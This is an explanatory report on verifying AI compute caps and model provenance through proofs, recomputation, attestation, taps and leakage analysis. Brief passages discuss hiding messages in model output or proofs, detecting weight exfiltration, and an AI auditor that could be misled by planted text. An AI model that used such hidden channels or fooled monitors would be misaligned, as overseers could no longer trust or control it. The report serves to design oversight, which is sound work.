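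The difference matters because writing a token takes more GPU time than reading one. A multiple of 72 implies that ordinary serving handled about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU, a rate much easier to reach when reading tokens than when writing them. If Song is right, proving an answer would take less than 72 times as long as writing it.

Figures for other systems are even harder to compare:

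- *DiFR* quotes 803 seconds for zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, and multiplies this to get 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas one pass can cover a finished answer.
- zkGPT proves a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 has less than a thousandth as many weights as Maverick.
- DeepProve covers every token of a generated answer, so its times don't compare with those for a single pass.
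- *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer. The 24 milliseconds that dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, gives for it is the time to check one layer, not to prove it. Unlike FlashProve, its commitments would not withstand a quantum computer.
- *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a design that can support a 671-billion-weight model, which is different from a timed proof of one.
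- Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report that their method adds only 0.97 percent to the provider's time on Llama 2. They measured its resistance to particular attacks, which is weaker evidence than a proof that covers every operation.

The company Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's system can handle texts of 16,000 tokens, but it rounds the numbers in matrix products to integers, and the company calls its benchmarks alpha results. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that a real-time proof for a frontier model now looks plausible in the coming years.

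### Proving the arithmetic that the service ran

Song's own design keeps the service's floating-point numbers. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for picking tokens. The service runs as usual and records the values that pass between operations. Afterwards, the prover checks randomly chosen blocks of the calculation, allowing for the rounding error that each block's operation can cause. Every block starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic.

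The check is meant to catch a provider that uses a cheaper model for the whole answer. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half the computation wrong and still pass. This setting takes 315 samples because the provider derives the random picks from a hash and could retry until it got favorable ones. If someone else supplies the randomness, 153 samples keep the chance of error below one in a million. Catching a provider that gets 10 percent of the computation wrong takes 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much proving as the default.

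Song estimates that even under a strict setting, a provider could save 34 to 55 percent of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens by ignoring words with little influence. The resulting error would stay within the rounding allowance if the check sees only the outputs of attention. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps everything secret.

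### What carries over to training

Training includes the same forward pass as inference, so faster proofs of matrix products help with both. FlashProve also handles mixture-of-experts models, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues left to future work in their design for training. In reinforcement learning, a proof of inference could show that the declared checkpoint generated a given batch.

However, the backward pass is missing, and the weights change after every update. Committing to a 400-billion-weight model after each of 1.15 million updates, at 39 minutes per commitment, would take one machine 85 years, but 16,384 machines could do it in about two days.

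Proving all the arithmetic would still take far longer than the training run, so sampling would remain necessary. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 24 times as many weights per token as Maverick, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so FlashProve's rate would fall from 110 tokens per second to about 1.5. For 15.6 trillion tokens on 16,384 H100s, the proof would take about 20 years, or roughly 107 times as long as the run. This is about a tenth of the lowest multiple that VeriLoRA's figures give, though part of the gain comes from a newer chip.

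Number formats also matter more in training because rounding differences build up from one update to the next. Checking blocks separately, as Song does, would avoid that build-up, but an error tolerance that is reasonable for catching a cheaper substitute model could let a forbidden document in the training data go undetected.

### When the model has changed since the check

Companies update their models often, and even a small update changes the hash. If the developer cooperates, it can declare the parent model's hash and submit the record of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is usually short, so a neutral facility can repeat it in full. Checking is harder when a developer denies any connection between two models.

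*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units inside a neural network's layer can swap places, together with their weights, without changing the output. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 5 in one should resemble unit 5 in the other no more than it resembles the other's unit 900, but a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's units in the same order.

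The tester measures how similar the same-numbered units in the two models are, then shuffles one model's units and measures again, 99 times. If the original order matches better than every shuffle, the chance that unrelated models would produce this result is 1 in 100, whatever data they trained on. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. However, an inspector comparing 210 unrelated pairs at that threshold would expect about two false matches, so a serious accusation needs more shuffles.

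A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the units before handing over the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore also provide a version that matches units by their behaviour before comparing them. This version could show, for example, that Meta made Llama 3.2 3B from a cut-down Llama 3.1 8B. Its error rate is estimated from experiments and has no mathematical guarantee. Both tests need the weights of both models, so for secret models they should be run in a neutral facility.

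When an inspector can only query the suspect model, the best option is the data-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which identified most of the fine-tuned models they tried it on.

The tests on weights cannot detect distillation, because the smaller model starts from its own random weights and so is independent of the larger one in the sense that Zhu and colleagues test. The evidence is in the smaller model's training text. Kuditipudi and colleagues could recognise a model's writing from a few hundred tokens by comparing the model with versions made by repeating the last part of its training in a different order. For a model like Llama, repeating the last 1 percent of the run would take 264,000 chip-hours per version. An inspector could apply this test to the smaller model's committed dataset, but only if the larger model's developer agreed to help. Alternatively, that developer could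 watermark its model's output in advance.

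## Measuring how much confidential information leaks

A check that reports only pass or fail sorts the possible secrets into two groups, so it reveals at most one bit. A series of n checks can give at most 2^n different sequences of verdicts, so it reveals at most n bits, however the inspector chooses the checks.

This limit protects the weights well. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 6.5 trillion bits, and a daily check gives the inspector at most 365 bits a year. Copying the weights at that rate would take about 18 billion years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compressing a smaller Llama model to about 0.1 bits per weight. With the same compression, copying the 405B model would still take about 110 million years.

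Small secrets are much less safe. Suppose a developer chose one of a million possible combinations of settings. The inspector numbers them, asks whether the developer's choice is above 500,000, and halves the remaining range with each question. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, 20 verdicts are always enough to identify the choice.

### Putting a number on a leak

Computer scientists who study quantitative information flow compare what an observer doesn't know before and after seeing a program's output. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives the usual definition:

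leakage = uncertainty before the output − uncertainty after it

The most common measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible secrets, where p is the probability that the observer gives each secret. If a million possible secrets are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

| Questions answered | Options left | Uncertainty left | Leaked so far |
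|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 500,000 | 18.9 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | about 977 | 9.9 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 | 1 | 0 bits | 19.9 bits |

A verdict reveals less when the inspector expects it. If the inspector is 95 percent sure that the developer will pass, the verdict reveals 0.29 bits on average.

These figures are averages, and a rare answer can reveal far more. Suppose the inspector asks, "Is the secret option 7?" The answer is almost always no, so the average leakage is 0.00002 bits, but a yes reveals the whole secret.

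A developer who worries about that case can instead measure the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try, as described in *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010). The question about option 7 doubles that chance, from one in a million to two in a million, and each doubling counts as one bit. *Quantitative Information Flow* also describes a third measure, the average number of guesses needed to find the secret, which the question lowers by only about one, from 500,000.

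*Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) shows that such measures can rank two programs differently by how much they leak. For example, a check that returns "option 7", "option 8" or "neither" leaks 1.6 bits by the one-try measure, more than a question that halves the range, but almost nothing by Shannon entropy. The two sides should therefore agree on a measure before agreeing on a limit. A single pass-or-fail verdict leaks at most one bit by either measure.

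### Questions that build on earlier answers

An inspector learns the most when they can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. For example, if an inspector knows only that a run used between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, but can ask whether the total is below any cap they choose, nine questions are enough to find the total to within 1 percent.

If the two sides fix nine caps in advance, the verdicts can form only ten patterns, because a run that stays under one cap also stays under every higher one. The verdicts then leak at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, instead of nearly 9. But the inspector can't follow up a suspicion with a new question, and the developer knows what to prepare for.

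Baker and colleagues treat the amount that auditors see as adjustable, from a single yes or no to as many intermediate results as the auditors want. A few kilobytes can't hold a large model's weights, but Baker and colleagues warn that they can hold an algorithm or a small amount of training data.

Attacks on commercial language models have shown how much an attacker can learn from limited outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of two OpenAI models, the number of values that pass between their layers, for less than $20. A model's last layer turns those values into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is 2,048, any list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 basic lists, so an attacker who collects enough lists can calculate the width. The attack also recovered the last layer's weights, apart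 from a transformation that doesn't affect the output. For services that return only the chosen token, Carlini and colleagues described a slower version that adjusts the odds until the choice changes, much as an inspector could move a cap until the verdict changes.

Newer work suggests that limiting outputs helps most with large secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) finds that checking a model's answers could slow the theft of its weights but would not stop small secrets from leaking.

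### What escapes outside the verdict

The formal measures count only what the observer is assumed to see. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011), for instance, covers only deterministic programs that finish and counts only their declared output, but an inspector at a real check can see several other things.

Running time reveals how much computing a training run used. Suppose a facility with 370 H100s takes 30 days to repeat 1 percent of a run. From the chips' approximate speed, the inspector can calculate that they did 3.8×10^23 FLOP and that the whole run took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, even if the developer agreed to prove only that the total was below 10^26 FLOP.

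Memory and storage reveal the size of the model. A checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight, so 21 drives of 28 terabytes can hold the opening checkpoints of 115 segments for a model with up to about 426 billion weights. A developer has little reason to bring many more drives than it needs, so an inspector can get a good estimate of the model's size by counting them.

Network traffic gives a similar estimate. In a set-up like Meta's, each GPU exchanges about 19 gigabytes after an update. At six bytes per weight, this implies that each GPU holds about 3.2 billion weights. Multiplying by the 128 GPUs that share one copy of the model gives the model's total number of weights.

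Proof size can reveal the dimensions of a model's matrices, because sumcheck adds one more polynomial to the proof each time a matrix doubles in width. Some systems prevent this leak by compressing every proof to the same size.

The inspector also learns from the history of the checks. A repeated check suggests that a machine failed or that the developer brought different files. If the developer may refuse individual questions, it will refuse those with damaging answers, so a refusal can be as informative as a verdict. Even without refusals, a check that can end in "pass", "fail" or "no result" can reveal up to 1.6 bits, compared with one bit for a check that can only pass or fail.

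Each method exposes some of this information even when it works as intended:

| Method | What a party can learn besides the verdict |
|---|---|
| Neutral facility | Running time, storage and type of chip, and from these the approximate size of the model and the run |
| Attestation | Which servers and software versions ran, and from the weights hash, when the model changed |
| Ordinary zero-knowledge proof | Architecture and training method |
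| Sampled zero-knowledge proof | Number of layers and steps, training schedule, FLOP count and volume of traffic |
| MPC | Size and order of the operations, and so most of the architecture; the developer learns the length of the test |
| Homomorphic encryption | The inspector learns the response time; the developer learns the length of the test |
| Statistical tests | Any passages the developer opens, and any scores released with the verdict |

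### Do zero-knowledge proofs hide the architecture?

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs for AI do not keep a model's architecture confidential, and cited three systems as evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their 2026 design does keep it confidential. They argue that an inspector could infer only the number of layers and the approximate scale, and that developers already disclose both under the rules the design would serve.

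The two papers describe different kinds of proof. In the systems that Baker and colleagues cite, the two sides build the equations for one particular network, so anyone who can check the proof knows the network's structure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead use one public program for all models, and that program reads the architecture from the secret training specification.

The paper's design could hide an unusual activation function or a new kind of layer, but it reveals more about the model's dimensions than just the number of layers and a rough scale. The appendix lists the length of the run and the training schedule as public, and each step's proof includes a public running count of FLOP. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, that count rises by about 3.9×10^19 per step at the largest batch size, 16 million tokens. If the public schedule includes the batch size, an observer can divide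 that increase by 16 million tokens and by 6, the approximate number of FLOP per weight per token, to get about 405 billion weights.

The inspector can then estimate the width. In a standard language model, the number of weights is roughly 12 × layers × width². The hash chain shows 126 layers, so the width is about

√(4.05×10^11 / (12 × 126)) ≈ 16,400

Llama's actual width is 16,384. The developer could prevent this calculation by hiding the running count and proving only that it stays below the cap. This would still reveal the number of layers and the time needed to prove a sampled entry, which grows with the width.

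Disclosing the scale to a regulator is also different from disclosing it to a rival state. Baker and colleagues are right about the systems they reviewed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a credible way to hide design details, but nobody has built the complete system yet.

A plain hash of the traffic through a network tap doesn't protect a message that the inspector can guess, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a secret key, hidden from the inspector, to compute the hashes. But in the strongest version of their design, the inspector owns the tap that has to hold the key. They leave open what happens if someone compromises the tap.

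### A checking program that leaks on purpose

The leaks described so far are side effects of checking. An engineer working for the inspector, or a bribed engineer working for the developer, could also deliberately write a checking program that leaks a secret.

The simplest signal is a false verdict. The program could send one bit by failing an honest developer whenever some hidden condition is true. This is conspicuous, since a false fail leads to an appeal and a closer look at the code. The signal would be less conspicuous in borderline cases, where either verdict looks plausible. The program could also signal by varying when it finishes.

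Random values let a dishonest program leak more information. Zero-knowledge proofs need them to hide the secrets, and an outsider can't tell a truly random number from one that carries an encrypted message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that hidden messages in a language model's text can be almost as large as the amount of randomness in the text. Likewise, a message hidden in a proof can be almost as large as the amount of randomness in the proof.

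The size of a proof limits how much information it can leak. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a compressed proof to take up about 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits. That is far too small to hold the weights, but it could hold a two-page training recipe more than 30 times over. Their plan for a whole run includes 10,610 proofs, which would total about 17 billion bits if the developer sent each one separately. That is more than 40 percent of what a model of Llama's size would need at 0.1 bits per weight. Most of a proof can't vary freely, so the real capacity is smaller. Combining all the proofs into one file would bring the limit back down to 1.6 million bits, but the inspector would have to wait until the end of the run to receive it.

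The developer can also pick the seed for the random values, run two independently written versions of the proving program with that seed and compare the files. If both versions follow the same exact specification, the files should be identical. This would double the computing for the proofs, from 0.33 to 0.66 percent of the training budget by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate.

In MPC, a dishonest inspector may also be able to learn about a secret by sending a faulty message that stops the protocol only if the secret has a certain value. Each stopped run should therefore count as one of the inspector's permitted checks.

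### Defences and what they cost

Limiting the number of checks puts a firm bound on how much information can leak, but the bound may be too loose to protect small secrets. Twelve checks a year with three possible outcomes each can produce 531,441 different records, enough to identify one option out of half a million. The limit therefore works best when the questions are also agreed in advance. The drawback for the inspector is that hardware failures and appeals use up checks it wanted for other things.

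Making every check take the same total time hides how much work each one required, but it leaves machines idle. If a check takes 10 days and the facility always waits until day 30, its 370 chips stand idle for 20 days, or about 178,000 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, that costs about $355,000. The developer can similarly hide the model's size by bringing extra drives filled with random data.

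A limit on output rate stops a program from sending out large files, though it also makes failures harder to diagnose. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the content of messages as well as their size. If the developer knows which tests will run, it can work out the expected answer and confirm that the message contains nothing else. Baker and colleagues also suggest restricting what tests can do, for example by letting them run the model but not read individual weights. The developer could surround the equipment with metal shielding to block radio signals.

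An AI auditor could make it easier to ask flexible questions while keeping outputs small. It would read the secret files, decide what to examine next and report only a conclusion. Unlike a human assessor's memory, its memory could be wiped afterwards. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such a system would take one to four years to develop. They point out that models would have to get better at resisting manipulation, since the developer's files could contain text written to mislead the auditor. Both sides would also have to trust the auditor's judgment.

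### Adding noise to a verdict

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result to limit what an observer can learn from it. The two sides choose how large a difference between secrets to hide, and a parameter ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. The probability of any given output can then differ by at most a factor of e^ε between two secrets that differ by no more than the chosen amount.

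Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and the two sides want to hide differences of up to 10^24 with ε = 1. The program adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its typical size is the difference to hide divided by ε, which is 10^24 here. The program then compares the noisy total with the cap. If the true total is a distance x below the cap, the probability of a wrong "fail" is

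½ × e^(−x / 10^24)

A developer above the cap has the same chance of a wrong "pass".

| True total | Correct verdict | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 | Pass | 0.3% |
| 9.9×10^24 | Pass | 45% |
| 1.01×10^25 | Fail | 45% |
| 1.5×10^25 | Fail | 0.3% |

For the two developers near the cap, the verdict is only slightly more accurate than chance. The program could repeat the check with fresh noise and take the majority verdict, but it would need about 300 verdicts for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time. The privacy losses add up, so the guarantee for all 300 would be ε = 300, which is practically no protection.

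The two sides could ask developers to leave a margin instead. A developer that stays below 7×10^24 has only a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly failing, but it gives up 30 percent of the computing the rule allows. A dishonest developer just above the cap would still often pass.

Noise is even less useful for hiding a single design choice. With ε = 1, a check of whether the developer strips markdown can give the true answer at most 73 percent of the time. An inspector can't allege a treaty violation based on a check that is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Noise is better suited to statistics about many developers or documents, where individual errors largely cancel out.

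### Leakage that nobody has measured

Zero-knowledge proofs have the strongest privacy guarantee, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines it as covering only the exchange between the prover and the verifier. It doesn't cover what someone could learn from how long the prover's computers took or how much electricity they used.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues limit their claim further, to proofs made one after another within one audit, so it doesn't cover proofs running at the same time. They acknowledge that parts of the argument rest on accepted results that they haven't fully worked out for their system. They list what becomes public but don't calculate how many bits it reveals about the model.

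For the other methods, researchers have estimated the leakage through individual channels, such as the 13 bits that Cankaya and colleagues calculated for a faked hardware failure. Nobody appears to have measured the total leakage from a complete check of a training run, including leakage through timing, storage, traffic and appeals. Calculating it from the code would be difficult, because a training run uses millions of threads and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* argues that the classical measures of leakage don't suit programs with many threads.

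An experiment could give a first estimate of the leakage. The developer would prepare two sets of files that differ in one secret choice but should get the same verdict. The facility would pick one set at random and run the check on it, and an independent team would use everything visible from outside to guess which set it was. If the team guessed right 75 percent of the time, the check would leak at least about 0.19 bits about that choice. A reliable figure would take perhaps 100 runs, so the experiment would have to use a small model. It would also miss any signal that the team didn't think to look for.

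## Choosing among the methods by trust, cost and readiness

How much leakage a developer will accept depends on who is checking. A company may not mind if a regulator learns the approximate size of its model, while a government may refuse to tell a rival even that. The methods also differ in whom each side must trust, how much extra computation they need and how well tested they are.

| Method | Who must trust whom | Overhead for a very large run | Largest demonstration | Still missing |
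|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral facility | Both sides trust the building, its guards and the checking program | Repeating up to about 1% of the run, plus deterministic training | Repeated updates of models with up to 2 billion weights, outside such a facility | The facility, and exact reruns of work from thousands of chips |
| Attested chips | The inspector trusts the chip maker and the seals on the servers | 10–13%, measured on one server | Training on eight GPUs | Fast protected links between servers, and resistance to physical attack |
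| Full zero-knowledge proofs | Neither trusts the other's machines, but both rely on the proof code | Roughly 100 to 1,800 times the training | One fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights | Much faster proofs that cover floating-point arithmetic |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs | The inspector trusts the network taps | 2–10%, projected | No complete version | A proof of backpropagation on real GPU arithmetic, and a way to match traffic to arrays |
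| MPC | Each side trusts only itself, plus a dealer if they use one | Years of data transfer, even over thousands of fast links | Fine-tuning a model with 355 million weights | Protection against cheating at this scale, and the chips' exact rounding |
| Homomorphic encryption | The inspector trusts the developer to calculate correctly | About 18,000 times the ordinary computing | Fine-tuning a model with 1 billion weights, with the data's owner taking part | Evidence that the calculation was correct, and much faster bootstrapping |

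Full zero-knowledge proofs, MPC and homomorphic encryption are too slow to check a whole frontier run. They still suit smaller jobs, such as scoring a model on a secret test or adding up confidential totals.

### Two rival states and a cap of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose two rival states agree to cap each training run at 10^26 FLOP, but neither will show the other its weights or data. A cap on computing is one of the easier rules to check. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, and how it is divided between training and running models, among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

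One state declares that it used 9×10^25 FLOP to train a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens. Its rival suspects that it used twice as much compute. At the speed Meta reached, the declared run would take 52 days on 50,000 H100s.

The states first have to decide who builds the hardware. If they rely on attestation, at least one of them has to trust chips from the other's companies, and designing new chips that both trust would take years. They could instead leave the developer's chips as they are, without trusting them, and record what passes through the cables. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a set-up for a building's boundary, much like the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose. In this set-up, the operator checks each of the inspector's hashes before it leaves the building.

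To check training, the inspector also needs devices on the cables between servers. These would cost $4,000 per server, or $25 million for 6,250 servers, a little over 1 percent of the price of the chips.

Next, the developer keeps a training transcript with a committed checkpoint every 100 updates, which divides the run into 18,750 segments at 16 million tokens per batch. The taps provide a separate count of the updates. To limit undeclared work, the states also need a chip register and electricity readings from each site.

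The developer could also record the finer hashes that sampled proofs need, because nobody can add them after the run. If sampled proofs later become practical, the states could use them on earlier runs.

The inspector chooses the sample by considering where a developer could hide the extra training. If the developer trained on twice the declared tokens and spread the extra updates evenly, every segment would contain 200 updates instead of 100, and repeating any one segment would reveal the discrepancy. If the developer packed the extra updates into a few segments, the weights would probably have moved unusually far in those segments. The inspector therefore picks the first and last segments, the 20 with the largest movements and 58 at random. These 80 segments account for 3.8×10^23 FLOP, or 0.43 percent of the run's compute.

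That is as much computing as repeating 1 percent of Llama's run, so a neutral facility with 370 H100s could do it in 30 days. The harder decision is whether to send 80 checkpoints, each a complete copy of the model at some stage of training, to a building in a third country. Sampled proofs would allow the weights to remain in their home country, and under MIRI's plan the states could switch to these proofs later without replacing the taps.

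The facility announces only its verdict, on a date fixed in advance. The treaty allows one check per declared run, so the inspector can't search for the true total. The rival still learns how many chips each site has and how much electricity it uses. A state that considers those facts secret can't join this kind of agreement.

### When a segment doesn't match

Comparing hashes alone would fail almost every honest developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent chip error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. This run takes 62.5 million GPU-hours, so even the lower rate gives 625 errors. If each error fell in a different segment and changed the weights, a random check of 80 segments would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one error.

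When a segment doesn't match, the checking program should therefore measure how far apart the two sets of weights are. One wrong calculation will usually leave them close together, while 100 hidden updates should leave them much further apart. Measuring the distance makes sense for a compute cap, because exceeding the cap by a meaningful amount takes a lot of training. It would work poorly for detecting forbidden data, because the effect of a single document could be mistaken for a chip error.

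A segment outside the agreed distance starts the staged appeal, with a deadline for both sides. During the appeal, the model could stay locked with one key from each state. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The two states might give a neutral country a vote on whether the model stays locked.

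They also need to agree on the penalty before the first check. A state that weighs the odds will comply if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If the check catches 95 percent of violations, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain. If a cheating state can explain away half of those findings as hardware faults, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain.

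### A regulator and a company

A domestic regulator enforcing the same cap can make different choices. It may be willing to trust Nvidia, and unlike a rival state, it can search companies, fine them and legally protect employees who report violations. MIRI notes that some tools for international verification would be more than a domestic regulator needs, because companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law.

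The company would keep its existing chips and use attestation to report its total, on servers that the regulator has registered and sealed. The check would run in the company's data centre and release only the hashes that identify the run and the model, and whether the total stayed under 10^26.

The regulator could do without encrypted links between GPUs, which slow training, if measured boot and the threat of prosecution gave it enough confidence. For a company whose chips couldn't have reached the cap even at peak speed, it would need only a chip count and the dates of the run.

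If an attestation is missing or wrong, the regulator can open an ordinary investigation and order the company to produce its records under confidentiality rules. Someone could still extract a key from a server, but the company would have to keep everyone involved quiet for years. The same confidence would not be justified for a developer working for its own government, which could protect those people instead of prosecuting them.

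### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues would not rely on a single method against a rival state. They propose six largely independent layers, each of which could, if fully built, verify compliance on its own:

- Security features in AI chips, such as confidential computing, could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They depend on suppliers that a rival may not trust.
- Network taps work with existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.
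- Analog sensors, such as power meters, show whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. The inspector also needs a trusted cluster to repeat some of that work.
- Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but a small and loyal group of cheats may never produce a whistleblower.
- Interviews with staff are also simple, and only as good as the interviewer's ability to detect lies.
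- National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, though they may struggle to convince third parties.

If each of the six layers had only a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, and the layers were independent, at least one would detect it 95 percent of the time. False alarms also accumulate. If each layer had a 2 percent chance of raising one, an honest state would face at least one false alarm about 11 percent of the time. The layers are not fully independent, however, because a government that keeps a project to a few trusted people weakens whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence all at once.

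Baker and colleagues consider the layers based on people the most readily available, since the technical layers still need substantial research. Their chip layer uses confidential computing. They had estimated an enormous overhead for zero-knowledge proofs and left them out of the six layers.

### What to build first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that estimate for older proof systems but draw the opposite conclusion about priorities. A treaty that relies on attestation depends on the few companies that control the design of AI chips. They expect that chips made for verification would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install across whole clusters. Open designs would take longer, since rival states would have to agree on them. A proof can run on today's GPUs, and they think a deployable proof of concept could exist within about 36 months.

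However, their timetable compares the 36 months needed for a proof of concept with the six to ten years needed to get chips installed in clusters, which is a later stage. Their design also needs new hardware, since nobody has yet built the open, formally verified tap they want. The two states above could also avoid both proofs and custom chips by using a neutral facility with ordinary GPUs. The argument about suppliers is stronger, because even a perfect enclave doesn't help a state that can't trust the company holding the certificate keys.

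They also argue that verification has to exist before negotiations begin. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and still has no system for verifying compliance.

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then let the data centres restart. The advantage of a shutdown is that inspectors can tell far more easily whether a data centre is running than what it is computing. But at $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, and a shutdown would also stop services that the treaty was not meant to ban.

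AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to conduct unnoticed if inspectors worked alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, questioned them and examined the equipment, as they do at nuclear power plants and banks. That seems plausible for a large run in a building that inspectors can enter, but it would be much harder for them to tell a run of 9×10^25 FLOP from one of 1.1×10^26 this way.

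A partial halt would let data centres serve approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in building checks for this kind of halt first, and *AI 2040* explicitly recommends doing so. These checks are easier because the weights stay the same, but they can't enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP because such a cap allows some training. Lui cautions against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into these checks, but doesn't reject work on them.

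Between rivals, the main advantage of coarse measurements from outside is secrecy. A power meter that reports only slow averages can't leak a model, and the inspector doesn't have to trust data from the developer's chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this coarseness as a possible advantage where leaks are the main concern. But electricity use doesn't reveal how efficiently the chips worked. If a site's power use is consistent with anything from 30 to 40 percent of peak speed, a run estimated at 9×10^25 FLOP using the lower figure would be 1.2×10^26 using the higher one. A developer could also try to make training look like ordinary model serving, and MIRI points out that indirect methods are hard to protect against deliberate deception.

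### Where the camps disagree

Much of this disagreement is about time. If an agreement has to start within months, only inspections, electricity readings and some form of shutdown are available. With a few years to prepare, a neutral facility and taps look more realistic than either new chips or complete proofs. That ranking could change if someone proved a full training step in the GPU's own arithmetic, or if chip makers found useful changes to firmware and circuit boards, which they can alter later in a product's design than the chip itself.

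The domestic and international cases differ in how far the chip supply can be trusted. Baker and colleagues can put chip security first among their layers because other layers back it up. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the main evidence to remain reliable even if every vendor is suspect. A reliable test for doctored chips would narrow this gap, but inspectors don't have one.

The camps also differ over which secrets to risk for more precision. Recomputation can check a cap closely, but it requires copies of the weights to leave the developer's control. Outside sensors avoid that risk but have a wide margin of error. Proofs are precise and don't require moving the weights, though the sampled design still reveals the number of layers and other details of scale. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, two states that could accept a 30 percent margin of error might need only sensors and inspectors. To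 detect a 10 percent violation, they would need recomputation or proofs.

### Who was building prototypes in late 2026

Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, says a small group of engineers is working on this technology. Amodo, one of the main companies, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. It hopes to check, for example, that a cluster only runs models, that a particular model has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data.

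*AViD Workshop 2026* reported in May that Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for recomputing a model's answers. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described early measurements of chips' power use, which they hope will distinguish broad kinds of work without revealing secrets. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the Future of Life Institute initiated an earlier workshop, where Kulp, Cankaya, the hardware-security company TamperSec and others met to plan the work.

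Mauricio Baker of RAND has proposed that an inspector fill a data centre's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then ask for parts of that data back. In an initial test by Amodo, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, so it may be better to keep storage drives out of the racks.

Work on proofs has less secure funding. Manifund's *Postdoc on verification protocols for frontier AI training* describes a team that plans to run experiments and build prototypes, but the requested money would fund Wang's post for only four to twelve months. Anthropic's FlashProve is much further along, though its proofs cover a model's answers rather than its training.

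Governments could speed this up. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton urges Britain's AI Security Institute to join existing projects before launching its own. Milton runs Amodo and so has a commercial interest in that advice, but a government partner could provide a large training cluster to test the taps on, which a small company can't easily get.
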